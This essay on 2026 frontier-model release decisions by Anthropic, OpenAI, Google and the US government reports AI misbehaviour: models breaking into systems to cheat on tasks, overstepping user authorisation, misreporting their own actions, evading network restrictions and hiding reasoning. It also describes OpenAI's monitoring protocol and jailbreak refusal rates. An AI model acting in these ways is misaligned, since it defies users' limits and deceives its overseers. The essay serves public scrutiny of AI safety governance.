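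But Congress had not set up a procedure for deciding whether AI models are safe to sell, and the government used an export control instead. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls against frontier models. The control did not fit the danger very well. A bypass is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, yet Americans could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to identify them.

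Officials had a good reason to keep the technique secret, since publishing it would have helped attackers. But that doesn't explain why they told Anthropic so little, when Anthropic had to repair the weakness. They also could have stated how much danger they would tolerate, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, without revealing the technique. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission won the Supreme Court's deference with a public record that explained its assumptions, but voters had no comparable record for judging this order.

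An election entitles a president to make many decisions, but it doesn't make each one the result of democratic deliberation. Parliament-style debate was hardly possible in an emergency, but a law could have required the government to publish a summary of its reasons within a few days and to let the order lapse unless a court or an independent panel agreed to extend it. Lafont's test is whether people can contest a decision and get it changed. Anthropic got the order changed through private talks, but its customers had no comparable way to object.

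Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Axios reported that Amodei had called for it two days before the order. In its response to the order, Anthropic repeated the call but said the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company also had a commercial interest in a slower process, because its product would stay on sale in the meantime.

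OpenAI faced milder pressure. On 26 June it said that, at the administration's request, it would limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved. It added that it did not want this to become "the long-term default", as O'Brien reported. Although this was a request and not an order, OpenAI might not have felt free to refuse, since it had just watched the government shut down a rival's models. Officials chose which businesses could use the model, much as Anthropic had chosen its partners in April.

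David Sacks, an investor who co-leads the president's technology council, blamed Anthropic for the increased scrutiny. He said Amodei had come to Washington in April and told officials, in effect, that he had created a cyber weapon. If Sacks is right, the company's own warnings led officials to take a narrow bypass more seriously. That would give developers an incentive to describe their models less frankly, since they might attract less attention.

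### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. A model meets the company's definition if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

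OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two weeks without reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra whenever it was used with tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimated that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

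On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. Staff therefore built another test from 20 flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently. During that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

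This determination also involved interpretation, because OpenAI's definition refers to "many" systems and the company had to infer from two successful attacks that Astra could do the same elsewhere. A developer eager to avoid the label could have waited for more examples. OpenAI read its threshold cautiously, whereas Anthropic had read its biological threshold narrowly when it assessed Mythos Preview.

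OpenAI then released the model. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that selected organisations would get it first, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it within days. Only a small group of testers would get the most powerful cyber abilities.

This was consistent with OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards when a model crosses a threshold but doesn't forbid its release. The threshold concerns what a model could do for someone who got past its protections. The decision to release depends on how likely that is and how much harm would follow. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Heron's developer had reasoned the same way.

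A rough formula shows what OpenAI had to weigh:

expected harm = harmful requests × share the model answers × average harm from each answer

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Sol therefore answered about 4.8 times as many as Astra (41% against 8.5%). If both models received the same requests, Astra would still be riskier if its answers did more than 4.8 times as much harm on average. The difference in harm is hard to measure, but Astra's greater skill at writing exploits suggests that its answers would do more harm on average than Sol's.

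Besides refusals, OpenAI uses filters and watches for suspicious accounts. These protections matter because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>). OpenAI would need to notice the failed attempts and close the account before one succeeded.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack computers without permission. It gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol extremely hard tasks and left them a way to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one that best followed its developers' intentions.

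The UK AI Security Institute's result was less reassuring than OpenAI's. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported at the end of September that the institute had found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, in which it tampered with software its targets relied on. Both results can be correct, since a model may behave well in one setting and badly in another. But a reader who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have been too confident about how Astra behaves.

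Outsiders had more to examine than in June. OpenAI described its main results before the launch, promised a fuller system card at launch, and began reporting the two previously unknown flaws to the software's maintainers. It had also said that it would let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. But outsiders would get the detailed evidence only as the release began, which limited how far they could influence the decision.

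Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the launch. Sam Altman had shown a new model to senior officials and members of Congress in Washington during the summer, and Mowshowitz presumed in *AI #179 Part 2* that it was GPT-6. Officials could have asked OpenAI to wait, as they had with GPT-5.6 Sol. But a demonstration by the chief executive is a poor substitute for a test, because he chooses what officials see.

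Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, a risk OpenAI accepted on its customers' behalf.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In tests it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, and it reported its own actions less accurately than its predecessor did. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools even when doing so could be unsafe.

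OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the highest level of cyber capability because it trusted the safeguards and the model's conduct. It shelved the newer version because that conduct had got worse, and did not say that the new version had crossed another capability threshold. A model's capability does not determine whether it stops to ask permission before acting.

GPT-6.1 Astra also had one improvement: it was less likely to give up on a difficult task. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Jain described a "trade-off" in matters of safety. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, the old model finishes 80 and oversteps its permission once, while the new one finishes 90 and oversteps three times. The new model finishes ten more tasks but commits two more breaches, so it is an improvement only if one breach is less bad than leaving five tasks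 unfinished.

A user who wants a spreadsheet tidied might accept that exchange, but a hospital whose patient records the model could alter would not, nor would a stranger whose computer it might enter. Jain's team could count the breaches, but knowing how models work doesn't settle how many finished tasks would justify a breach.

Outsiders had no released model to test and relied largely on Jain's description. The public accounts don't make clear who inside OpenAI made the final decision. Developers waiting for the model could complain, but neither they nor anyone else could examine the tests and argue that the bar was too high or too low.

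The decision hurt OpenAI enough to make its stated reason fairly credible. It abandoned the launch a day before its annual developer conference, and companies seldom invent faults in their own products. But OpenAI had other models to sell. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that it had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its range a week earlier. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and it had paused work with tools on its most capable models after another internal model got round network restrictions on 20 September. A launch that went wrong that autumn would have done the company unusual damage.

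### The decisions side by side

| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who determined the danger | Anthropic | Anthropic, then the government | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who judged whether the risk was acceptable | Anthropic | Anthropic, then the government, then both in negotiation | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What outsiders could inspect | A long model card, some of the flaws, and for partners the model | The model while it was on sale, and Anthropic's account of the bypass | Test results, and the model with restrictions | A summary of test results |
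| Who could object effectively | Anthropic's board | Anthropic, in private talks | OpenAI's board, and officials informally | OpenAI's board |

Capability thresholds settled none of these decisions. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview even though its policy permitted release, and OpenAI released Astra even though the model had reached the highest level in its framework. GPT-6.1 Astra failed a standard of conduct, and the government cited no threshold against Fable 5. In each case someone had to decide which risks were worth taking, so technical knowledge explains less of the outcome than the companies' long reports might suggest.

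The public had little influence over any of the decisions. Fable 5 was the only case in which anyone outside the company had the power to overrule it. The government used that power but published fewer reasons than either company had.

These cases are a poor guide to how careful developers usually are. Suppose a developer holds back three models in a year and releases ten. If the press reports every hold but only one of the releases, readers will see three holds in four cases, or 75%, although the true share is 3 in 13, or 23%. Journalists and companies both have obvious reasons to publicise a decision to hold back a dangerous model.

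The decisions also influenced one another. The Fable 5 order preceded the government's request about GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Hugging Face attack changed how OpenAI trained and tested Astra. They are therefore not four independent tests of whether companies can be trusted. Most of the detailed evidence comes from the parties themselves. Amodei and Jain can explain why their companies acted, but when caution, fear of regulators and fear of bad publicity all favour the same decision, readers cannot tell which of them motivated it.

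The cases also cannot show who was right about the danger. Fable 5 returned with a new filter, so a summer without incidents would be little evidence of whether the old filter was good enough.

### From release to internal use

Google announced its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and limited access to vetted cybersecurity experts. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* compared this with Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview. Google voluntarily gave the American government early access and said it would gather testers' comments before a wider release. Early testers found a flaw in software used by hospitals around the world that had exposed personal information. Google said other advanced models had missed the flaw. The discovery supports the head-start argument and shows why it matters which organisations get access first.

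Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent external testing and whether the model might have deliberately underperformed in biological tests. Publishing the report lets critics question Google's methods, but Google still decided who could use the model.

By November some people at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that a careful release was possible. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report, cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain in some tests. The most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new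 ones.

Because the sources were anonymous, readers can't tell how many colleagues shared their views. But the report shows that "the developer's judgement" can hide serious disagreement among the developer's own experts. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. Outsiders who defer to a company in such a dispute are deferring to whoever runs it, who may not be the person who understands the model best.

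Keeping a model inside the company only partly protects the public. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI had since deactivated it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI said that internal models must now pass an alignment evaluation before its staff can use them. Permanent secrecy would also leave a few companies with abilities that nobody else had, and patients and researchers would get only the uses those companies chose to sell.

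Anthropic acted at an earlier stage, delaying the first phase of training its next model from November to January. UA.News reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers to safety, monitoring and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and had repaired over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said that he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. Outsiders can see whether the company waits, but they can't easily check how it decides that security has improved enough.

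Such delays are voluntary, so a company can end them when it likes, and they may become harder to sustain. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, so it now has many more investors who could object to a costly pause. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reported that on 30 November Amodei and OpenAI's leaders pointed to their own voluntary pauses while calling for tighter rules.

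Members of Congress wanted to hear from the employees as well as the executives. After Mills's report, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. A hearing would let legislators question specialists who disagree with their employers and ask the companies to reply. The employees would need legal protection to speak freely, and parts of their testimony might have to stay secret. But legislators would learn which points the experts dispute, which is hard to discover from a company's announcement of its final decision.
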